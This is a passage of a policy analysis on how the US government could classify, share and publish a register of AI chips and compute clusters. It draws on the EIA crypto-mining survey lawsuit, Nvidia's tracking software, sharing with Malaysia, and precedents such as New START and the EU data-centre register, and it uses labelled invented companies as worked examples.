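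The miners said that revealing proprietary information would do them irreparable harm and that EIA had no lawful authority to collect it, KERA News (2024) reported. Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) quotes the plaintiffs' complaint about "sloppy government process" and "contrived and self-inflicted urgency", as well as invasive data collection. Better secrecy might have answered the objection about proprietary information but not the one about legal authority, and EIA could still have faced a lawsuit over the emergency procedure.

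The miners also had some reason to expect publicity, because EIA's job is to publish statistics. These include figures for individual power plants, though EIA keeps company answers to some other surveys confidential. After the settlement, it told Fortune (2024) that it still hoped to give the public "a clear understanding" of how much energy miners used. It could have done so while keeping individual answers confidential, but not if the totals were classified.

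BIS sent AI companies a mandatory survey of its own on 26 January 2024, the same day EIA got its approval. No AI company seems to have sued over it. BIS was acting under the Defense Production Act, which has a confidentiality clause, and it surveyed a handful of companies that wanted good relations with Washington. The absence of lawsuits can't be credited to the clause alone, because the two surveys also differed in their legal authority, the companies involved and the procedure. The safest conclusion is that a confidential, unclassified survey can go ahead without a legal challenge, and that a hurried procedure makes a survey easier for reluctant companies to challenge.

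### What the chip industry says about tracking

Chip companies have objected to a compute record mostly for reasons other than secrecy. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia reportedly took a different view in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that the company's representatives responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). As a cosponsor, Foster has an interest in saying so, and he admitted that Nvidia never put it in writing. The company did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

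Nvidia's conduct since then makes Foster's account more believable. On 30 November Nvidia announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement for its neocloud customers abroad. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about one large cluster's worth. The tool was optional when Nvidia introduced it in December 2025. In November Nvidia reportedly made it a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

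Politics explains the timing of Nvidia's announcement better than any change in secrecy. Nothing in the Chip Security Act had become more secret since March, but Nvidia made its announcement three days before senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export controls. On the day of the hearing, the Act cleared its last obstacle to inclusion in the defence bill.

Cost is also a weaker objection than it was, because Nvidia's tracking software is free to customers (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Customers still have to install and run it, and other chipmakers would have to build their own. Nvidia could also lose sales if foreign buyers disliked the tracking or if inspectors found that some of its customers were smugglers.

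Whether chips can be tracked remains a fair question, because honest customers are much easier to track than dishonest ones. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that customers install a program that sends data from their machines to a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud service. A smuggler could decline to install it. Nvidia has not said what happens to cloud companies that refuse (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). Nvidia and the industry association could both be right if Nvidia meant that it could locate cooperative customers' chips and the association doubted that anyone could track every chip.

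Nvidia stresses that its location-checking software cannot disable a chip and that customers can inspect the code, which helps to reassure foreign buyers who fear a hidden US off switch. Those buyers might accept location checks more readily if they could also see what the US government recorded about them, but they could not see a classified record.

Comments on the 2024 BIS proposal fit the same pattern. The Center for Data Innovation objected that computing power is a poor measure of a model's danger, and that volunteers who build open-source models together often cannot say who owns the result. The trade bodies that wanted secure storage also asked BIS to collect less. This evidence suggests that cost, feasibility and lost business drive most of the opposition, and that fear of disclosure is a secondary concern that companies expect ordinary confidentiality to address. But public statements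 are an imperfect guide to companies' motives, because a company that wants to hide its capacity from rivals may find it more respectable to object to the paperwork.

### How to separate secrecy from cost

BIS may already have useful evidence in the responses to its 2024 survey, including which questions companies skipped, disputed or answered late. Fear of disclosure probably explains answers with little detail to short questions about companies' defences and future plans, while cost more likely explains difficulty with long questions that required data from several departments.

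An experiment would be more convincing. BIS could ask several hundred holders of exported chips for the same data and vary two things at random. Half would get an ordinary promise of confidentiality, and half a promise that BIS would also keep their answers on a classified system. Separately, half would be asked to fill in a blank form, and half to correct a form that BIS had already filled in from export records. Inspectors would then visit a sample of sites in each group and count the chips.

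If promising classified storage made the answers much more accurate, that would be a strong argument for it. If the prefilled form helped more, BIS should spend its money on better forms. The experiment would not work for large domestic clusters, because 15 companies are too few to divide into groups, and one cautious legal department could change the result. BIS would do better to let each of those companies choose between the two kinds of storage, and tell them what each kind would prevent them from seeing later.

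## What secrecy does to sharing with allies and export-control partners

A record of exported chips describes property in other countries. If a server in Malaysia stops responding to location checks, an analyst in Washington may notice, but cannot search a warehouse in Johor or hold a container at the port. Malaysian customs officers and police can do both if someone tells them where to look. The secrecy rules for the record determine how much US officials may tell them, and how soon.

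### The countries that have to act

BIS's November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so these are the countries where BIS most needs help. None of them belongs to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Five Eyes export enforcement agencies formed a group in 2023 to share information, but smugglers have little reason to route chips through New Zealand. Thailand is a US treaty ally, while Brazil and Indonesia belong to BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia.

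The rule may soon require help from many other governments. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), exporters also need a licence to send chips to a data centre in any country if they know the data centre gives companies from China, or from other places under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 760 H100 chips, which would need roughly one megawatt. Nobody could identify a cluster that small in satellite images, so BIS would have to rely on records and local inspectors.

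BIS will consider each licence application for the five countries separately. It will weigh how effective the country's export controls are and how well it coordinates with BIS on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. But a government can hardly coordinate if it does not know who has the chips. On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

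BIS will soon hold much of that list, from licence applications and the monthly reports exporters must file on exempt buyers. Malaysia has much less of this information. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* (2025) describes a directive on advanced chips that leave or pass through the country, and The Japan Times reports that exporters must give the government at least 30 days' notice. Smugglers are unlikely to give notice, and officials do not learn from the directive which chips have arrived.

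Malaysia plans to fill the gap with a law requiring data centres to disclose their electricity use and how many chips they import. The government expects to put the bill to parliament in 2027. Johari said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* that for now the ministry has no details from operators about their customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in the same article, said that most operators had promised their clients confidentiality and that a landlord may not know who ultimately uses the computers.

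### A shipment missing in Malaysia

Suppose Selat Compute, an invented company, rents space in a Johor data centre and imports 64 servers with eight advanced chips each. One Monday, all 512 chips fail their location checks. BIS's record gives the address, the seller and the serial numbers, but by then the servers may be in a warehouse near the airport, about four hours by air from Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that Johari acknowledged that real companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips legally and then shipped them abroad.

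If the record is confidential by statute, a BIS official must find legal authority before sharing it with Malaysia. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act provides for access by Congress, GAO and other federal agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. The Secretary of Commerce could find that telling Malaysia is in the national interest. Or Commerce's lawyers could argue that no such finding is needed, because the section forbids only public disclosure and a confidential message to a customs service is not public.

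The Justice Department took a similar view of the earlier export statute, but it addressed only sharing between US agencies. Section 1761(h) also protects information "obtained or furnished" in connection with international agreements, so Congress evidently expected Commerce to exchange some data with other governments. A cautious lawyer would still want the Secretary's finding, because an official who discloses business secrets without legal authority commits a crime.

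The Secretary could make a finding in advance that covers missing chips and a list of partner agencies. A duty officer could then phone Malaysian customs on Monday with the address and serial numbers. Without that finding, the request would have to go up through the department, and the servers might be moved before it was approved.

The officer could not make that call if BIS had marked the record Secret NOFORN. NOFORN means that no foreign government may see the material. Agencies use the marking mainly for intelligence, so the compute record would be most likely to carry it if some entries came from informants or intercepted messages. Even without the marking, an official needs approval to give Secret information to a foreign government.

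The table compares the steps. The waits are guesses, since agencies do not seem to publish how long such requests take.

| Step | Confidential by statute | Secret NOFORN |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to tell Malaysia | The Secretary's finding: none needed on the day if a standing one exists, otherwise days | The agency behind the marking must lift it or approve an unclassified extract: days or weeks |
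| Agreement with Malaysia | A written promise of confidentiality, which officials can sign in advance | None for an extract; for anything still Secret, a security agreement that can take years to negotiate |
| Delivery | A phone call or encrypted email: minutes | The same for an extract; an embassy courier or approved system for anything still Secret: a day or more |
| Who reads it | The customs officer on duty | The same for an extract; only vetted officials for anything still Secret |
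| Use in a Malaysian court | Needs Commerce's consent: days or weeks | Needs declassification: perhaps months |

In urgent cases, Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head give classified information to people who could not normally receive it, but only to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Missing servers would probably not qualify.

A clear classification guide could shorten the wait. If BIS classified the register only as a compilation, individual entries would remain unclassified, and the duty officer could send the Selat Compute entry much as under statutory confidentiality. BIS would have to state this plainly in the guide. Intelligence agencies also write some reports with a "tearline", below which they repeat the main facts without revealing the source.

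But Malaysia wants the whole list of importers, and the compilation rule allows BIS to classify such a list. A guide that allowed the release of single entries would help BIS ask about one company, but it would not meet Johari's request.

Another restriction applies to the shipment details that exporters file electronically with the US government. As of May 2025, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 30.60* forbade exporters to give the official filing to a foreign government for any purpose, though the Secretary of Commerce could release it in the national interest. Malaysia might therefore need two decisions from Commerce, one for the entry in the compute record and another for the export filing. The seller could probably still hand over its own invoice, since the ban covers the official filing.

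Malaysian officials would want documents as well as a tip. Johari said he had not yet seen documents showing that data-centre tenants had traded chips, and that he needed to know who had re-exported them and what manifests they had submitted. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. His deputy promised a review under Malaysian law and "based on the available evidence", according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. An extract with no source might be enough for a search, but a prosecutor would need more.

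A partner with evidence can act under its own laws. *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure* (Gao and Hawkins) describes how Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025 for allegedly misleading Dell and Super Micro about who would use a batch of servers. The servers went on to Malaysia, where officials said they had found no evidence of fraud. Investigators in each country could examine only part of the route, and the sellers were American companies. A US record of the chips' locations would have helped both governments.

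### NOFORN among close allies

NOFORN also hinders sharing among countries that trust each other. Byman (2025), an essay on intelligence sharing, argues that the US release system puts security ahead of sharing. Its procedures are complex, and officials often default to NOFORN even when the information does not involve highly sensitive sources or methods. The essay also attributes some of the difficulties to allies. The US State Department's list of critical foreign sites, which leaked in 2010, could not be shared even with the governments of the countries where the sites were.

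Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership in September 2021, mainly to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The United States marks information about naval reactors NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals) even when it is unclassified, and Australia needed a treaty before it could receive any. The three governments signed one that November, and it took effect in February 2022, nearly five months after the announcement. That was fast for a treaty, but they had shared intelligence for decades and badly wanted the project to work. Naval reactors are among the most closely guarded US technologies, so sharing a compute record should require a less formal process.

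Later reforms addressed obstacles to exporting weapons and technical data. In 2023 Congress extended to Britain and Australia a provision of the arms export law that had named only Canada, according to notes in the U.S. Code. From September 2024 the State Department let the three AUKUS partners make many transfers of military technology without a licence. These changes include no guidance on when an official should leave NOFORN off a document.

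The Pentagon set a closer precedent in December 2023, when it revised its policy on classifying space programmes. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates decades-old classification policy for space programs* (2024) reports that officials wanted to work better with allies and industry, and to address the overuse of "special access" programmes, which exclude even people with clearances unless they are specifically approved. Such a policy makes sharing possible, but officials still have to review the documents and decide who gets access.

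### Warnings about satellites

The US military's satellite tracking is one model for warning other countries without giving them the secret data. The military keeps the fullest catalogue of objects in orbit and publishes most of their paths, but it leaves out its own secret satellites, and for years it kept its most precise calculations largely to itself. The American company Iridium received no warning before one of its working communications satellites hit a dead Russian satellite over Siberia in February 2009.

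Secrecy was only part of the reason. The military had too few people and computers to check every satellite for near misses, and it was not routinely checking Iridium's. The published paths were so imprecise that they produced far more alarms than the company could act on.

The military fixed much of this while keeping its secrets. Within about a year it was checking hundreds of working satellites and telling their owners, including foreign ones, the time and distance of predicted near misses. By 2019 it had signed a hundred agreements to share more detailed data with governments, companies and other organisations. Satellite operators who received a warning did not need the full catalogue. Similarly, a customs officer who had a warehouse's address would not need the full chip register.

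The comparison is weaker after the warning arrives. A satellite operator can move its satellite and loses only a little fuel if the warning was wrong, but a customs officer needs legal grounds to seize someone's servers and may have to defend the seizure in court.

Partners sometimes want the United States to publish less. In 2007, French officials said their radar had found 20 to 30 objects missing from the US satellite catalogue. They suggested they might publish those objects' orbits if the United States kept publishing the orbits of French military satellites. Governments with their own chips to protect could seek a similar bargain over compute records, and might refuse to contribute to a record that Washington made public.

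### Laws that allow sharing without publication

Section 1761(h) lacks a specific clause on sharing information with allies, but Congress included one in a December 2025 law on American investment in sensitive technologies in countries such as China. *50 U.S.C. § 4588* exempts filings under that law from the Freedom of Information Act and bars officials from making them public, but it lets the Secretary of the Treasury give information important for national security to a government body of a US "ally or partner".

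The U.S. Code's *§ 4588. Exemption from disclosure* lets only the Secretary direct and authorise the disclosure, which must go no further than national security requires and be subject to suitable rules on confidentiality and classification. The section also permits disclosure when the parties consent, and the publication of anonymised data. Congress had used very similar wording in 2018 for filings with the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States.

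The word "partner" matters for chips because it seems broad enough to cover Malaysia, which has no defence treaty with the United States, while leaving the choice to the Secretary. The consent provision could also be useful, since a server maker that suspected a customer of deceiving it might gladly let officials pass on the sales file.

The 2025 clause is part of the Defense Production Act, the statute BIS relied on for its 2024 survey, but it does not cover survey answers. Section 705(d) covers those, and it has no exception for allies. The clause also permits sharing but does not require it, so a busy or reluctant Secretary could leave Malaysia's request unanswered.

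The US law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the government to give international inspectors and other member states the information the Convention calls for, even if it is confidential business information (*22 USC 6744*). Member states declare plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors from an international body in The Hague visit them. American companies file their declarations with BIS, so the bureau already has experience collecting private companies' data for foreign readers.

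Congressional committees can also request the data, much as they can under the export clause, and other federal agencies can obtain it to enforce the law. Enforcement hearings are closed under the Code of Federal Regulations unless the judge has good reason to open them.

Companies get more protection from this law than from the export clause. An agency that wants to release their confidential information in the national interest must normally give them 30 days' notice, and a hearing if they object. An official who knowingly leaks the information can go to prison for up to five years, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act. The section also applies to the international inspectorate's employees, though the United States might have trouble prosecuting one who is in The Hague.

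The thirty-day notice requirement applies to releases in the national interest, not to information the Convention requires the government to share, and officials can skip notice when national security or law enforcement requires it. A law for compute records could make the same distinction. Partner agencies would get an alert at once, because thirty days would be far too long in a case like the servers in Johor, while a company would have time to object before anyone published its data.

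No treaty on computing power exists, so applying the chemical law's approach would require some international agreement, though it could be a modest one. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and dual-use exports, tell each other about licences they have refused and keep this information confidential without a common classification system. However, the Arrangement includes Russia and none of the five countries in the November rule.

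### The nuclear list of 2009

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) receives declarations that resemble a register of compute sites. Under an agreement that took effect in January 2009, the United States tells the agency about civilian nuclear facilities and related research and manufacturing, but may leave out anything of direct significance to national security. The IAEA must protect this information and limit which staff can see it. Like some data exchanges under arms control treaties, this arrangement lets rivals inspect each other without making the data public.

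A draft of the first US declaration to the IAEA became public through a US government mistake. President Obama sent the draft to Congress in May 2009 for review before it went to the IAEA, and the government's printing office published it online as an ordinary congressional document. It ran to more than 260 pages and covered hundreds of civilian sites, with maps of some. The printing office took it down after the Federation of American Scientists drew attention to it in early June, but copies stayed on the internet.

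Steven Chu, then the energy secretary, was concerned mainly about details of a uranium store at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. GAO examined the release, and officials at the responsible agencies said in its report that December that the release did not appear to have damaged national security. Those officials had an interest in playing down the mistake, and six months was a short time to judge the damage. But they had also removed classified information before sending the draft to Congress, which limited what the mistake could reveal.

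GAO attributed the error partly to the draft's IAEA marking, "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive". The marking has no legal meaning in the US system, and some of the people who handled the draft did not understand how to treat it. The same confusion could arise if BIS sent Malaysian officials an extract marked CUI. They have no duty to know what the label requires, so BIS would have to spell out in the agreement who may read the data, how to store it and whether anyone may publish it.

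### The risks of telling partners

Malaysia might publish the importers' names. Johari wanted them partly to record in what The Straits Times called a "public registry". He may have meant a government register that isn't open to everyone, but Commerce would need to know before sending a list. If Malaysia published the list, competitors would learn who had bought the most advanced chips, and companies might blame BIS.

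Malaysia also has its own interests. China was its largest trading partner in 2025, accounting for 17.7% of its trade. On the day Johari asked for the list, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia would not accept conditions that stopped China or other countries from investing and producing chips there, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*. His government had told data centres to comply with the US rules and avoid the blacklisted Megaspeed companies, so he was not refusing to help. But some Malaysian officials may be less eager than BIS to find a well-connected smuggler.

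One corrupt customs officer could ruin an investigation by warning the smuggler. The smuggler already knows where the servers are, but would learn that BIS had noticed and could move them the same night. If BIS learned about the theft from an informant, the warning could also endanger that person. These are good reasons to protect the source and choose the recipient carefully, but they apply less to an ordinary sales record.

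Classified agreements have not kept spies out of partner governments either. Herman Simm, who was responsible for protecting NATO secrets at Estonia's defence ministry, passed them to Russia for years before his arrest in 2008. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, sold Five Eyes secrets to Russia from 2007 until his arrest in 2012. Both had passed security vetting. A customs service without comparable vetting could be easier to penetrate, though nobody has good figures for this. But a spy there would gain only the entries BIS had sent.

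BIS could classify the register and still share it by using a marking that allows release to named countries. A Secret register open to Australia and Britain would work well for joint analysis of smuggling networks, since both have cleared staff and long-standing agreements. Sharing a classified register would work badly in Johor, where a Malaysian official with access might be unable to show it to the officer at the airport or the landlord of the data centre.

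Some governments do share more once they have a formal agreement to protect secrets. Japan and South Korea, for example, had to pass much of their intelligence on North Korea through the United States until they signed one in November 2016. They had planned to sign it in June 2012, but South Korea called off the ceremony less than an hour beforehand, after protests at home. In 2019 South Korea announced that it would end the agreement, then suspended that decision. An arrangement for missing chips could hardly wait four years for such an agreement, or depend on one that a quarrel over history might interrupt.

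Secrecy can also protect a government from political trouble at home. Byman notes that partners can suffer diplomatically and politically if their relationship with US intelligence becomes public. Malaysia might well not want it known that it had told Washington about a Chinese company's servers. Johari has said he is prepared to give US authorities information about sites with particular chips on request, and he would presumably find this easier if the information stayed private.

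Classification would protect those answers, but existing law might too. If Malaysia sent the data under an international agreement, section 1761(h) could keep them from the public without a Secret marking. A congressional committee could still release them, however, and after the publication of the China licensing records in November, Malaysia would have reason to ask about that risk before sending anything.

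## Records that are partly public and partly secret

BIS could give different parts of a record different classification levels. A customs officer could then see the address and serial numbers they need, and a journalist could see which companies have filed, without either learning where Larkmoor keeps its security cameras. Governments have divided registers this way for decades. The divisions often last, but officials sometimes draw the line between public and secret information in an odd place and take years to move it.

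### Dams and pipelines

The US Army Corps of Engineers keeps the National Inventory of Dams, which lists more than 90,000 dams. According to a congressional research paper posted by FAS, federal agencies own about 3% of them and states regulate more than 73%. About 16% have "high hazard potential", which means that a failure would probably kill someone, not that the dam is in bad repair.

The US Army Corps of Engineers restricted access to its National Inventory of Dams after the attacks of September 2001. About ten years later, a journalists' group prepared to publish the data again, but the Corps was still withholding each dam's hazard rating and physical condition, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. Reporters could fill some of the gaps from older copies of the inventory and from state databases. The Corps could not recall the older copies, so its restriction mainly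 hid what had changed since 2001.

The Corps then opened the inventory further. DredgeWire's *USACE Publishes Policy Update for Inundation Maps* (2021) describes a circular from the previous October that let the Corps publish maps of the land that would flood if a dam failed. In 2021 the Corps added the maps for its own dams to the inventory. Alexandra Ubben, who manages dam and levee data for the Corps in Kansas City, said in the U.S. Army's *Full transparency* that the Corps had wanted to be more open and that the inventory had become "a really useful tool". Arizona Public Radio (2022) reported that by May 2022 the public could see hazard ratings and conditions for more than a quarter of the dams.

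The Corps still let states and federal agencies withhold some details, and the conditions of some of the biggest dams stayed hidden from the public. The inventory gave neither a hazard rating nor a condition for the Rockwall-Forney Dam, which holds back a lake that supplies water to more than a million people around Dallas. According to The Independent, the city, which owns the dam, gave the Associated Press an inspection document that rated it high hazard and described a fractured floodgate and a large void in the rocks lining one side. A city official said none of this was of immediate concern. If BIS let companies or states choose which fields to withhold, the largest clusters could be hidden in the same way.

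The US Department of Transportation gives the public a less detailed version of its national map of large oil and gas pipelines than it gives officials. The public can look up pipelines one county at a time and see who operates them, but cannot zoom in far enough to find a pipe's exact location. Officials with a password can zoom in further and see more about each line. The department closed the map to the public after September 2001, later reopened it in this limited form, and has kept it that way since.

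The gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people in San Bruno, California, in September 2010 showed the limits of both versions. Many residents had not known the pipeline was there, although the public map already existed. The operator's records described the pipe that failed as seamless, but it had a badly welded seam, so even an official with full access to the data could not have found the fault there. BIS would likewise need inspections to catch a false chip count, regardless of who could read the records.

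### Nuclear arsenals under New START

The United States and Russia split much more dangerous data into public and secret parts under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Twice a year, each government gave the other a detailed list of its missiles, bombers and launchers, including where they were based. The public saw only a few totals for each side, including the number of deployed warheads, which anyone could check against the limit of 1,550. Either government could reveal more about its own forces, and the United States did.

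This arrangement worked for twelve years. It ended because Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and stopped sending data, not because of a leak. The United States then withheld its own detailed lists but still published its totals that May. The treaty and its duty to exchange data expired on 5 February 2026, and no successor seems to be in force.

The confidential exchange required both governments to take part, whereas either could publish its own totals alone. An international agreement on computing power would also depend on continued cooperation between governments. A national record would be more durable, because domestic law would still require companies to report even if relations with a rival collapsed.

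### The EU's register of data centres

The EU already has a register that resembles a compute record, and keeps most of the data confidential for reasons largely unrelated to espionage. Under a 2023 revision of its energy efficiency law, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report information including their electricity and water use every year. The European Commission publishes only combined figures, on an online dashboard.

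*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces how this happened. In its draft of December 2023, the Commission said it would publish the data "in aggregated form". Early in 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed the same new article, which made all data on individual sites confidential on commercial grounds. The final text of March 2024 included the article almost word for word. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, the companies meant the clause to block even requests made under the EU's laws on access to information.

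The Commission says confidentiality was always part of its proposal. That is plausible, since a plan to publish totals implies withholding the rest. But the earlier wording gave officials more discretion over individual requests. In early 2025 a senior Commission official told national authorities they had to keep all data on individual sites confidential. Reporters later requested the data in all 27 member states and say they met a "wall of silence" (Lighthouse Reports, *Data Centre Silence*, 2026).

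People close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that it feared operators would stop reporting if it published their data. But only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered only 80% of their data reliable. Confidentiality evidently did not persuade most operators to report, though even fewer might have reported without it. Some governments were also slow, and The Journal reported that Ireland missed the first two reporting rounds.

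Even the totals are hard to interpret with so many sites missing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*, gives the Commission's figure of 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity for 2025, an average of about 2.4 gigawatts. The article also mentions increases of 26% in electricity use and 52% in water use, based on incomplete data. Some of that growth could come from more operators filing reports. A published compute total would need a note saying how many companies had reported.

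In September 2026 the Commission proposed that every data centre in the scheme get a public label with grades from A to G, starting in August 2027, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). One grade would be based on the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, and a ratio of 1.15 or less would earn an A. Other data on the site would stay confidential.

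The label would reveal almost nothing about computing capacity. A site that uses 1.15 megawatts in total to run 1 megawatt of computers would get an A, and so would a site that uses 575 megawatts to run 500. That would suit someone worried about foreign planners, but not residents who want to know how much electricity and water a site takes. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) makes this objection. The newsroom has complained that the Commission is breaching a treaty on access to environmental information. The treaty's compliance committee was due to decide in November whether to accept the complaint, but no decision seems to have been reported.

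*MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to delete the secrecy clause. *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess*, in Miljö & Utveckling, reports that a Spanish member, Nicolás González Casares, called in committee on 10 November for consumption figures for every site. Parliament could object to the new regulation but not amend it, so members who wanted more data would have had to block the labels too.

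Kristina Irion, who teaches information law in Amsterdam, told Schmidt and Joyner that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. Doing that for thousands of exported chips would be slow, so BIS could instead decide once for each field in the record.

### One cluster, field by field

The table applies this approach to Larkmoor's cluster in Ohio. Suppose Larkmoor rents a third of the cluster to another invented company, Quenby, which trains AI models.

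| Field | Larkmoor's entry | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Larkmoor | Public | Outsiders need the names to notice who is missing |
| Region | Ohio | Public | A whole state is too large an area to help an attacker much |
| Street address | The address of the site | Confidential by statute, with a CUI label | Neighbours know it, but a complete list would save a saboteur work |
| Chip type and count | 120,000 H100s | Confidential by statute, with a CUI label | Rivals could use the exact figure, which outsiders can only estimate |
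| End-user | Larkmoor and Quenby | Confidential by statute, with a CUI label | Satellite pictures don't show who rents the chips |
| Security measures | Guards, cameras and network defences | Secret | They would directly help an attacker |
| Intelligence notes | A foreign service has approached a Larkmoor technician | Secret, or higher if the agency that supplied the note requires it | They could expose a source |

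Most people could still do their jobs. A journalist could compare the published names with company announcements and ask why a large operator was missing. A BIS inspector without a clearance could find the building, count the chips and ask who was using them. A congressional aide could check, without a secure room, whether Quenby had received special treatment. Larkmoor's guards would work from the company's own security plan.

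A few people would have less access to information. An independent researcher would not get the exact chip count. A security adviser at BIS would need a clearance to compare Larkmoor's defences with those of other sites. The technician's manager might not hear about the foreign approach unless the intelligence agency wrote a short unclassified warning. BIS should ask for one whenever it adds such a note.

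The Secret grade for security measures is the most doubtful in the table, because Larkmoor could argue that the government's claim to the company's filing is too weak to justify classifying it. If Larkmoor won, BIS could still protect the description under the confidentiality clause and store it on an isolated system. The compilation rule might also let BIS classify a map of clusters that share a substation.

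Records of exported chips need different grades of secrecy. Outsiders cannot see that Selat Compute, the invented company in Johor, has 64 servers, and publishing its name could show smugglers which buyers BIS knows about. BIS would do better to keep the operator and region confidential, publish totals by country where enough companies report, and pass individual entries to partner governments under a sharing clause.

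### Release dates for each field

Some secrets lose their value quickly. If Larkmoor tells BIS in January that it will start a large training run in March, the date is sensitive until the run begins and probably of little use to anyone a year after it ends. Chip counts stay sensitive for longer. Suppose BIS published Larkmoor's capacity of 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second after two years, and Larkmoor had doubled its capacity each year. The published figure would then be a quarter of its current capacity, 4.8 × 10^20. A rival could still learn about Larkmoor's past growth, but not its current size.

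A fixed delay before release doesn't suit addresses and security measures, because a site may stay in use for decades and a guard rota from five years ago may still be accurate. BIS could instead tie their release to an event, such as the site's closure or the replacement of its security system.

Disclosure delays in the US vary widely. Large investment managers must disclose many of their shareholdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter, while individual census returns stay closed for 72 years. Publishing chip counts and end-users after one or two years would let outsiders check BIS's decisions while some of the responsible officials were still in their jobs.

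A field would not become public just because its Secret marking expired. The protection in Section 1761(h) has no end date, so BIS would still have to withhold the field unless the Secretary of Commerce approved its release. The Secretary could approve in advance the release of all chip counts more than two years old, but a successor could withdraw that approval, so a release date in the law itself would be safer.

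Someone also has to act on the dates. McKernon and colleagues wanted AI developers to confirm or update their registry entries twice a year, and BIS could review its grades on the same two days. If no official gave a reason to renew a restriction, the software could lower the field to the next grade, after a check that the change would not expose other restricted information.

### A public report with a classified annex

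Many people would never need to consult the record itself if BIS published a good yearly report on it. The public part could list the operators of large US clusters and give the national total. For chips abroad, it could state how many BIS tried to find and how many it could not find. A classified annex could cover weak defences, shared substations and smuggling routes that informants had revealed to BIS.

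The Chip Security Act, as drafted, would not produce this report. Huizenga's version requires reports on the methods for tracking chips, which Commerce could deliver without revealing any figures from the compute record. Congress would have to add a report on the record itself and list what the public part must contain. Otherwise officials could move awkward numbers into the secret annex, as the US command in Kabul did with Afghan troop figures.

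Huizenga's text gives Commerce a good opportunity to settle the grades in public. Commerce must propose regulations within 270 days of the Act becoming law and ask for comments on how companies should share information securely. It could publish a draft table of fields and grades with the proposal. Companies could then say which fields they consider dangerous to disclose, and researchers could point out which ones outsiders can already work out.

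### When a total exposes one company

Even a total for three companies can reveal roughly how much capacity one of them has. Suppose all three have large clusters in the Midwest. Ostrand, a very large invented company, has a capacity of 8.0 × 10^20 operations per second, Larkmoor has 1.2 × 10^20, and Pellow, a small company, has 0.8 × 10^20. BIS publishes the total, 10.0 × 10^20.

Larkmoor can subtract its own capacity from the total and learn that the other two have 8.8 × 10^20 between them. If it assumes that all of this belongs to Ostrand, its estimate is only 10% too high. Repeated totals reveal more. If the next total is 13.0 × 10^20 and everyone knows that only Ostrand has opened a new building, they can work out that the building added about 3.0 × 10^20.

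Statistical agencies use a test for this problem, often called the p-percent rule. They publish a total only if the second-largest company could not use it to estimate the largest one's figure too closely:

total − largest − second-largest ≥ p × largest

With p at 15%, the left side for the Midwest is 10.0 − 8.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, and the right side is 0.15 × 8.0 = 1.2. The total fails the test, so BIS should not publish it.

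BIS could instead combine regions. Suppose fifteen companies across the country have 40 × 10^20 in total, and the second-largest has 6.0 × 10^20. The left side is then 40 − 8.0 − 6.0 = 26, far above 1.2. BIS could also publish a range for the Midwest, such as 5 to 20 × 10^20. Larkmoor would learn only that the other two had between 3.8 and 18.8 × 10^20. Or BIS could ask Ostrand for permission to publish the exact total, which it might give if it already publicizes its size.

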